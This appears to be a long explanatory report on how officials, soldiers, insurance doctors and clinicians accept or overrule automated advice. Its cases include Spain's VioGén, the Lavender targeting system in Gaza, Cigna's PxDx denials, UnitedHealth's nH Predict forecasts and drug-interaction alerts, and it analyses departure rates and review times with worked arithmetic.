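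The 55 deaths need a comparison with the number of women at each level. About 83 per cent of active cases were at negligible or low risk in 2024. If the same share had applied throughout, women at medium risk or above would have died at about four times the rate of the others:

(44% ÷ 17%) ÷ (56% ÷ 83%) ≈ 3.8

The tool therefore seems to separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, even though extra protection should have lowered the rate at the top risk levels. The calculation is rough, because the 98 cases are not a random sample and the shares at each level have changed since 2010. Whatever its overall accuracy, the tool placed the 55 victims in the group that received the least help.

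The low ratings are easier to assess using more common violence. According to the ministry, 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. These two levels covered 83 per cent of cases, so between 7 and 12 of every 100 women would have received a reassuring rating and then reported further harm. Officers raised about 5 ratings in 100, too few to cover all these women even if every increase had gone to one of them. But a low rating that carries a 14 per cent chance of harm is not necessarily a mistake, and an officer may have had no other information.

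The ministry points out that repeat attacks fell from 40 to about 15 per cent of cases over the life of the system. VioGén may explain part of the fall, but the law, the courts and police staffing changed over the same years. Eticas notes that researchers cannot ethically measure the system's effect by leaving a control group of women without it.

A low rating can also affect people meant to provide an independent check. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing VioGén's negligible rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her.

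### What changed in 2025

VioGén 2 began operating in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025). The protocol, set out in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025*, replaced rules from 2019. The negligible risk level was removed, leaving low, medium, high and extreme, according to the trade union CCOO. Police must also enter more information about the victim, and some women will receive a personalised protection plan, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Officials said they had planned the update long before the criticism.

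Under the 2019 rules, police could generally end active supervision in a negligible-risk case if no court order was in force and the circumstances did not advise against it. In a low-risk case, they could do so only exceptionally, after contacting the woman and reassessing her. If the new protocol keeps that distinction, dropping the negligible level should mean that women who would once have been rated negligible stay under supervision for longer.

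Departure rates from before and after the change won't be comparable. Officers used to raise some women's risk ratings from negligible to low. The tool now rates such cases low to begin with, so the departure rate could fall even if officers are no more deferential than before.

### The unequal effort of accepting and departing

| Tool | Who could depart | Rule for departing | Reported departure rate | Basis of the figure |
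|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Labour-office clerk | Clerk might have to justify a change | About 0.6% | Reported administrative figure |
| RisCanvi | About 100 validators | No duty to agree with the result | 5% or less | An official's estimate |
| VioGén | Police officer | Upwards only, if information supports it | About 5% | A 2014 study; officials in 2024 |

In each system, staff could accept the computed result by leaving it in place. To depart from it, they needed a reason and the time to find one, and they often had more work afterwards. In the version of VioGén that Eticas audited, police reassessed low-risk cases every 60 days and high-risk cases within 7 days. Raising a woman's risk level from low to high would therefore increase her reassessments from about 6 a year to 52 if the level stayed there, in addition to any patrols. A police union told the Times that in some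 places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

A simple model shows how such costs suppress departures. Let p be the official's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong. Correcting an error is worth B to the official, making a mistaken change costs L, and any change at all takes effort k. The official gains from departing when

p × B − (1 − p) × L > k

which is the same as

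p > (L + k) ÷ (B + L)

Suppose, with invented figures, that B is 10 and L is 2. If changing the result takes no effort, the official should depart from it when the chance of an error exceeds 2 ÷ 12, or about 17 per cent. If it takes a form and a conversation with a supervisor, and that effort counts as 4 on the same scale, the threshold rises to 6 ÷ 12, or 50 per cent. The official is just as good at spotting errors but now accepts results with a 17 to 50 per cent chance of being wrong. In signal detection terms, the criterion has moved while sensitivity has stayed the same.

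Fear of having to justify a change, as in Poland, raises both L and k. Heavy workloads raise k, and Eticas cites a 2020 study that found Spanish officers relied more on the automatic level when the pandemic increased their work. VioGén's rules also let officers raise a level but not lower it, however certain they were.

If overruling the system were easier, staff would also overrule it wrongly more often. Institutions could instead make accepting its result take some effort too. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggested to the Times that people should state their decision before they see the system's. The officer would then have to form a view in every case. Under RisCanvi, a second person already has to look at each result, but only after the program has produced it.

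## Lavender: reported seconds of review for AI-generated military targets

Lavender is software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. Unlike the three European tools, it has no published departure rate, and most public information about the people who reviewed its output comes from anonymous soldiers.

The war in Gaza began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240 on 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published in April with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relies on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They described human approval as close to a formality. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny this and say that an analyst examines every target independently.

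### From a score to a strike

In earlier wars, according to the officers, the military bombed only senior commanders in their homes. For each one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence, find the person's address and establish when they were home, which was feasible for a few dozen people. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank, and it did not know who most of the junior members were.

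Lavender supplied the names of suspected militants. Engineers fed it data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza, a territory of 2.3 million people, from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. Later in 2024, The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the military's AI systems and also reported a score. Its sources said a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed address and phone number.

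The officers' account gives the following sequence.

| Step | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Learned from examples of known operatives | Chose the examples, which included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry |
| Scoring | Rated residents from 1 to 100 | Nothing |
| Cut-off | Listed everyone above it | Set the cut-off and lowered it when targets ran short |
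| Review | Proposed a person | Checked that the person was male |
| Tracking | Signalled when the person was at home | Entered names into the tracking system |
| Civilians | Estimated how many were in the house | Set a limit in advance on civilian deaths |
| Strike | No reported role in the decision | Chose the bomb and authorised the attack |

People acted at most of these steps, but often on whole groups of targets. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Two sources said the limit in the first weeks was 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and a senior officer, called B. in the article, said it fell to five for a time before rising again.

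The estimate of who was in a house could be crude. A soldier told the Post that, when assessing about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, his unit counted the phones connected to a nearby cell tower to infer how many people were in a district, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. Like Robodebt's income averaging, the method applied an overall average to each part. If 2,000 of a district's 10,000 residents had stayed, the rate would be 20 per cent, but a building with 40 residents could still hold all 40. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, based partly on material that the military had put online, apparently in error.

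### The sample that justified a blanket approval

Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine. Staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and judged that it had identified affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 per cent of cases. The army approved the sweeping use of Lavender's lists on that basis. After that, the officers said, the army essentially asked them to treat the output as an order and did not require them to examine the reasons for it or the raw intelligence.

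If this account is right, the army measured the share of wrong advice before deciding how much checking to require, which the agencies in the earlier sections mostly did not do. It then used the result to reduce the checking, although it knew that about one target in ten was wrong.

The sample was large enough for a rough estimate. With 300 targets, for example, the margin of error around 90 per cent would be three to four points. However, the 90 per cent figure applies only to the cut-off in force when staff drew the sample, and B. said that the army lowered the cut-off on days without enough targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20,000 people score above a high cut-off and 10 per cent of them are wrongly marked. If a lower cut-off adds 17,000 people, of whom 30 per cent are wrongly marked, the list grows to 37,000 names with 7,100 errors, raising the error rate from 10 to 19 per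 cent.

The standard for a correct identification was also loose. One source who had worked with the data scientists objected that they applied the term "Hamas operative" to civil defence workers. B. said that when the army used a broad definition, the software began to propose police officers and civil defence staff as targets. A check that counts any link to Hamas as correct would miss such errors, because a person can work for the Hamas government without belonging to its military wing.

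### What a 20-second check could catch

B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage, handled dozens a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked that the person was a man, which he could usually tell from the voice. The military wings have no women in their ranks, so a female target meant the software had probably made a mistake. If the target was a man, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to a check of the expected civilian harm.

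This check could not find the error that B. considered most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 proposed targets include 100 wrong ones, and that 10 of the 100 are women. A reviewer who follows the rule perfectly rejects those 10:

catch rate = 10 ÷ 100 = 10 per cent

departure rate = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1 per cent

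The instruction to check only the target's sex limits the catch rate more than the 20-second review time does. A reviewer who followed that instruction but listened to each voice for ten minutes would get the same result.

The Post's sources described a wider range of practice, with analysts taking anywhere from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or from the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings and other sites. Two people said that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. That person accepted that the army had to halve the work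 in wartime but complained that it sometimes cut all of it.

The Post's reporting therefore supports the claim that some units, during some periods, checked only that a target was male, and it contradicts any claim that all reviews took 20 seconds. It is not fully independent confirmation, because both outlets relied on anonymous sources and some people may have spoken to both.

### The arithmetic of 37,000 reviews

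Four of the six officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. One officer checking all of them at B.'s speed would have needed

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

or about eight and a half days without a break. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's target centre around the clock early in the war. If they had shared the 37,000 reviews equally, the burden would have been as follows.

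| Time per target | Total | Each of 300 soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 617 hours |

On these assumptions, a three-minute review of every name would have taken each soldier about half of one 12-hour shift, so the length of the list does not by itself explain a 20-second check. Five-hour reviews would have taken about seven weeks of daily 12-hour shifts, and the army could not have investigated every junior suspect as it had once investigated commanders. One source defended the short checks on these grounds, saying that only senior targets were worth an officer's time.

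The calculation does not measure how much time anyone spent. B. described 37,000 as the peak and said the number kept changing with the cut-off. The military has not published how many of these people its officers reviewed, rejected or attacked, and not all 300 soldiers would have been reviewing Lavender's names. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that the army believed it had killed some 8,900 militants by May 2025. That is about a quarter of 37,000, but the count covers militants killed by any means, so it does not show how many of Lavender's names led to a strike.

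Review time is also an imperfect measure of scrutiny, because a quick approval may be well founded and a file can stay open for an hour unread. Some insurers have logged review times in their software, but the 20-second figure comes from one officer's memory of his own work. The number of departures is unknown, so the reported error rate can't be used to set a lower bound on the errors that reviewers missed.

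The officers also disagree about timing. The blanket approval came about two weeks into the war, but one officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another said that the tracking lists grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. The approval may therefore have governed many strikes, unless E. is right, in which case it governed few. The sources do agree that the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for bombing in homes by April 2024, so their testimony covers only the early part of the war.

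### The Israeli military's account

The Guardian received the findings before publication, and in its reply to the newspaper the military disputed the description of Lavender. The IDF said Lavender is "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to produce current information on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. It also said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

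A longer statement, IDF (2024), first published in June of that year and last updated on 19 October 2026, describes who decides:

- A trained and authorised analyst identifies each target under a binding procedure. The analyst cannot rely solely on a person's inclusion in Lavender.
- An authorised intelligence officer must approve the target.
- An operational commander, who is not the person who identified the target, decides whether to strike after considering legal, operational and humanitarian advice.
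- For each strike, the military assesses the expected advantage and the expected civilian harm individually. Its procedures do not permit strikes by category.

The statement calls the reports that software selects targets autonomously "completely false" and says the tools make analysis more accurate and less prone to error. In its reply to the Guardian, the military also denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, that unguided bombs were standard in developed militaries, and that its aircraft calculated the release point to make these bombs accurate.

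Much of this describes what the rules require. The officers complained that practice had departed from such rules, so a written procedure does not refute them. The October 2026 version still omits how many suggestions analysts rejected and how long their reviews took, which would be the most direct answer to the report of 20-second reviews.

The two accounts directly contradict each other on prediction. The +972 investigation cites a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who commanded the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that the military ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture is on the record, and the system he described fits the reported scoring better than a plain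 database does. But he was describing an operation in May 2021, and the officers said that the military had developed Lavender for the current war. The Post dates its development to 2020; if so, he could have meant Lavender.

### Written procedure and wartime practice

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, proposes that the military and the officers may both be largely right. In his reading, the military describes what the tools are designed for and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe how staff used the tools in the first weeks of the war, treating recommendations as approvals. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the reported 20-second reviews.

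Elliott's supporting calculation is weaker than his hypothesis. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that about ten military lawyers could have been on duty for targeting decisions at any time, giving each about 17 minutes per target. He doubts that they could have reviewed targets diligently at that pace. But those 100 hours came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, and the Post's sources say the military began the war with targets it had collected over years. The figures suggest haste in the campaign as a whole but provide little evidence about Lavender. A former military lawyer named Cox, replying below the article, objected that lawyers do not have to review every target and that Elliott had accepted unnamed sources uncritically.

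Mimran and Dahan (2024) defend the process on different grounds in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*. They call the reported check "a very preliminary one" and write that a target room with legal advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers then reviews each proposal and at times rejects it. Mimran is a former legal adviser to the military, so he knows its procedures, but he gives no rejection rate. Mimran and Dahan also concede that automation bias is hard to avoid when commanders must act quickly.

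If the target room worked as they describe, B.'s 20-second review would have been one of several checks. The testimony gives some reason to doubt their account. A., who served in a target operation room, said that officers applied the civilian limit to junior militants without examining each case. A former senior official told the Post that intelligence reports to commanders did not distinguish findings by software from findings by people. A commander reading such a report could not have known which proposals needed a closer look.

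*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Noah Sylvia's analysis for the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that nobody could fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. Sylvia (2025) noted a year later that the military had still not allowed access.

### Human choices behind the software

Several specialists think that focusing on the software obscures who was responsible. David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch similarly says in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that using such systems is a matter of "human decisions". RUSI also attributes failures of accuracy entirely to human choices.

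The officers' account supports much of this. People decided to treat junior members as targets and to attack them at home, fixed the number of civilian deaths they would accept, and lowered the cut-off when they wanted more names. Even a perfect version of Lavender would have left those policies in place, and a more accurate list might have led to more strikes.

But the software made the policy practical. B. said that once the process became automatic, "target generation goes crazy". The Post reported a similar change with the Gospel. According to a former chief of staff, analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and the system produced 100 a day. Without such tools the army could have adopted the same policy towards junior militants but would have struggled to find tens of thousands of them. The officers who reviewed individual names had little influence, because their superiors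 had already set the policy and the software had already selected the names. B. did not regret this. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

### Patriot in 2003 and Maven since

Official investigators did get access to the records and crews of an earlier military system, the US Patriot air-defence system. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing its two crew, and another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Other causes the board found included the software's broad criteria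 for classifying missiles and a probable fault in the aircraft's identification equipment. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later called for more operator involvement and control. Unlike an officer approving an attack on a house, these crews believed that a missile was coming at them.

The US military's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps staff select targets, raises the question of review time again. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described its use by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). With the software, a targeting cell of about 20 people could match the output of one with more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting the targets it dismissed as well as those it chose. Even if all 20 people did nothing else,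 that would leave 72 seconds for each decision:

20 people × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 decisions = 72 seconds

This is a goal for a whole cell, not a measured review time. The corps counts dismissals as decisions, so researchers could calculate a departure rate from its records if they also show what the software proposed.

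## Insurance doctors who signed denials in bulk

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, kept spreadsheets of how fast its doctors refused claims. The doctors averaged 1.2 seconds a case over two months of 2022, according to ProPublica, which examined the records with another news outlet, The Capitol Forum. For the Israeli officers, outsiders have only the officers' own memories of how long they spent on each name.

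Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds, and regulators expect that doctor to look at the patient's records. UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, told members in their plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Patients have sued UnitedHealth and another insurer, arguing that software took the doctors' place.

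### Cigna's list of procedures and diagnoses

Cigna's PxDx system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, lists tests and treatments, each paired with the illnesses for which Cigna accepts it. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who joined Cigna in 2010 to find savings, developed it with his team. Software compares each claim with the list and pays automatically if the diagnosis matches. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial. Former Cigna doctors said they signed in batches without opening any patient's file. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

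The savings came partly from cheaper paperwork. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process because a nurse screened the claim before a doctor reviewed it, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small bills.

When officials chose what to put on the list, they largely decided a whole group of claims before a doctor signed any denial. In 2014 they considered adding a test for nerve damage that Cigna had been paying for without review. They estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim, and they added the test.

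Muney argues that the list only picks out claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Opening the file would change nothing if the list were always right, but it was wrong about Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor whose $350 blood test in 2021 confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

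### What an average of 1.2 seconds means

The average is the total time divided by the number of cases, so the total is

300,000 cases × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

That is the combined time of all the doctors over two months. Three of them signed about 264,000 of the denials. One of the three signed 121,000, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

The figure does not mean that a doctor looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds. When a doctor signs 50 claims in ten seconds, each claim's share is 0.2 seconds, even if the doctor looked at none of them. A few longer reviews could account for the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors signed 295,000 claims at 0.2 seconds each and spent a full minute on each of the other 5,000:

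(295,000 × 0.2 + 5,000 × 60) ÷ 300,000 ≈ 1.2 seconds

A total of a hundred hours is enough for only 6,000 one-minute reviews, so at least 98 per cent of the claims got less than a minute, however the doctors divided their time. ProPublica does not explain how Cigna measured the time. If Cigna counted only the time a batch was open on the screen, the total would leave out any reading done elsewhere, though the former doctors' accounts suggest there was little of it.

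The spreadsheets also don't show how many flagged claims doctors decided to pay, which is needed to calculate a departure rate. Former doctors said the "PxDx" column counted denials, and neither Cigna nor the reporters have published the number of flagged claims doctors approved. That number was probably very small, because a doctor who does not open the file has almost no way to tell a wrong denial from a right one. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases, and ProPublica does not mention a similar score for errors caught.

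Few of the denials were likely to be reviewed on appeal. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would re-examine the other 285,000.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a later statement, quoted in Hilton's (2025) *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the company described PxDx as a simple process for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments, "not powered by AI or an algorithm". It said no patient is denied care, because the review happens after treatment, and most patients pay nothing extra even when Cigna refuses the claim.

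Much of this is consistent with the reporting. Checking claims against a list of accepted pairs involves no machine learning, though it is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of a fixed procedure. Maya Miller, one of the reporters, agreed in a PBS interview that the system also approves matching claims automatically. A denial issued after a test cannot prevent the test, but it can leave the patient with the bill, as happened to van Terheyden.

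Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss. At that stage, a court decides whether the allegations could support a claim, not whether they are true. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the patients to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also found three plaintiffs lacked standing, because a Cigna medical officer had stated that PxDx did not deny their claims.

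Drozd let the patients pursue a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run a health plan in its members' interest. Under the plan, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors' control of PxDx met this requirement. Drozd rejected this reading because it conflicted with the plain language of the plan. It would have allowed an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

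By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Its witnesses were testifying once for both this case and a second PxDx class action in Connecticut. The parties proposed that the patients apply on 29 October 2026 to represent everyone affected. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

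### A forecast of the day a patient will leave

UnitedHealth's case concerns forecasting software. The company's subsidiary naviHealth manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the government's insurance for older people. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

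The tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility, and gives a target discharge date. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT described it in a 2023 series, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. One of their cases was Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. In 2019 the tool estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days in arguing that she no longer qualified. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". Security Health Plan was a client of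 naviHealth, which UnitedHealth did not yet own.

A forecast like this can be accurate on average and still be too short for many patients. Suppose ten similar patients needed 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 17, 19, 21, 24 and 25 days. The average is 16.6 days, but four patients still needed care after day 17.

### How a target turns the forecast into a decision

NaviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and employees who did not comply faced dismissal, according to STAT's Online Journalism Awards entry for *Denied by AI*. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month* says the target applied whether or not Medicare's coverage rules justified more days.

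An overall target allows a longer stay for any one patient but limits how many patients can have one, because it treats the total forecast as a budget. If 100 patients each have a forecast of 17 days, the total is 1,700 days and the 1% margin is 17 days. One patient who develops an infection and needs 34 days uses up the whole margin. If ten patients each need 10 extra days, staff must cut at least 83 days from the other patients' forecast stays to meet the target.

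The threat of dismissal also makes it riskier for an employee to depart from the forecast. Under the model applied to the Spanish police, the employee therefore needs to be surer that the forecast is wrong before departing from it. Enforcing the target would also make the tool look accurate, because when staff end stays near the forecast date, the forecast seems to have been right.

UnitedHealth Group describes a different process in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which relies on sworn statements by company staff. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who decide each case on Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to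 help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies, but they choose the final dates themselves.

The forecast could still matter under these rules. Payment is at risk each time a coordinator reviews a stay, so an earlier review date gives the insurer an earlier chance to stop paying. The physicians see only the cases that coordinators refer, and a coordinator under pressure to meet the target might refer more cases. The tool could then influence which patients faced a denial even if a physician judged every referred case independently.

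### The claim of a 90 per cent error rate

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Their complaint alleges that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals", as quoted in *AI-Generated Denials*, and that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 per cent. That error rate is based on the share of denials reversed on appeal, although very few patients appeal, according to the complaint.

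As with Australia's aged-care reviews, the people who appeal are not a random sample, so a 90 per cent success rate does not mean that 90 per cent of all denials were wrong. Reversing a denial also does not show that the forecast was wrong. UnitedHealth says its physicians do not rely on the forecast, and if that is true, the reversals are not evidence about the tool.

A newer figure, reported in June 2026 by the inspector general of the US health department, is even higher. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had reversed 99.7 per cent of appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities. Two senators cited this in a letter to the company from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). The figure is strong evidence that the company could not defend the refusals that patients challenged, but it concerns admissions, not the end of a stay. UnitedHealth also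 says its coordinators have not used nH Predict in admission reviews since May 2023, more than a year before the inspector general's data, which are from June 2024.

The senators also wrote that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for these facilities more than doubled in the two years after the group bought naviHealth. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but the pandemic and other changes in those years may also have affected the rate.

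In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that Medicare law pre-empted most of the lawsuit, leaving only the claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and the related duty of good faith. The court must therefore decide whether the company kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, not whether each patient deserved more care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed the tool to replace physicians. It also covers evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors, which could show whether the company enforced the 1 per cent target. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code.

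Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to seek approval to sue as a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August the two sides still disagreed about whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

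### What the rules require of the human

Since January 2024 Medicare has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on the individual patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Medicare's guidance lets insurers use software to help predict the length of a stay, but not end payment on the prediction alone. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care for Medicare* describes a patient named Sullivan, whose coverage UnitedHealthcare ended while she had a surgical wound that needed a new dressing every day. Neither the denial notice nor the nH Predict report mentioned the wound, the kind of detail the rule is meant to make insurers consider. She stayed another 18 days, and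 the bill was $10,406.36.

Each insurer must also have a committee that reviews its policies every year, but the committee does not have to count how often clinicians disagree with the software.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars state-regulated insurers from letting an AI tool or algorithm deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the patient's circumstances. Signing 50 unopened files at a time would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, although the law sets no minimum time for a review. Insurers must periodically review how their tools perform, and state regulators may inspect the tools. Regulators could ask for departure rates, but the law does not require insurers to report them.

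In January 2026 Medicare began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a pilot in six states that adds AI-assisted prior authorization to selected services in traditional Medicare. Providers ask for approval before treatment and technology companies screen the requests, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so a clinician who overrules the software to approve a request may reduce the employer's income. Medicare says it will audit the companies, but its announced terms do not require them to publish how often their clinicians overrule the software.

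Members of the House of Representatives have asked Medicare to compare the guidance from such algorithms with insurers' actual coverage decisions, according to Public Citizen. For nH Predict, that would mean comparing each forecast discharge date with the date payment stopped. NaviHealth almost certainly calculated the gap between the two, because it managed its staff to a 1 per cent target.

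## Clinical decision support: alerts ignored and diagnoses followed

The doctors who signed insurance denials in bulk had little reason to look at each case. Doctors who treat patients see the software's advice one patient at a time. They usually dismiss prescribing software's warnings about drugs they have just ordered, but many adopt diagnostic software's rating of an image even when it is wrong.

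Both kinds of software are forms of clinical decision support, meaning programs that give clinicians information about a particular patient when they have to make a decision. Drug warnings mostly come from fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that are dangerous together. Most of the diagnostic tools below use machine learning, though the tool in one well-known experiment was fictitious.

### What an override means for a drug alert

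When a doctor enters a drug order, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age or kidney function, and shows an alert if a rule matches. The doctor can change the order, or override the alert and keep the order, often after giving a reason. The most common reasons are that the doctor will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before, according to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020).

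The override rate leaves out every order that the software let through without an alert. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors write 1,000 prescriptions, the software flags 50, and the doctors override 40 of those alerts. The override rate is 80 per cent. If no alert counts as approval, the doctors departed from the software's advice in 40 of 1,000 cases, or 4 per cent. RisCanvi rates every inmate, so its departure rate of 5 per cent or less is more comparable to the 4 per cent than to the 80 per cent.

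Alert logs also record the order that set off each alert, which shows what the doctor wanted before seeing the advice. Most offices never record such an independent baseline. If doctors override 80 per cent of alerts, the advice changed at most 20 per cent of those orders, so it is not decisive in practice.

### Four in five interaction alerts overridden

In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. They estimate that clinicians overrode 79.8 per cent of these alerts, plus or minus about seven points. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. The review is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but its range is similar to that in an older review by Poly and colleagues, which covered 23 studies of all kinds of drug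 alert and found override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent.

These rates do not show whether the doctors were right. In some studies, pharmacists or physicians reviewed the patients' charts and judged each override against published guidelines. The results vary greatly, even for the same type of alert.

| Type of alert | Share of alerts overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
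| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

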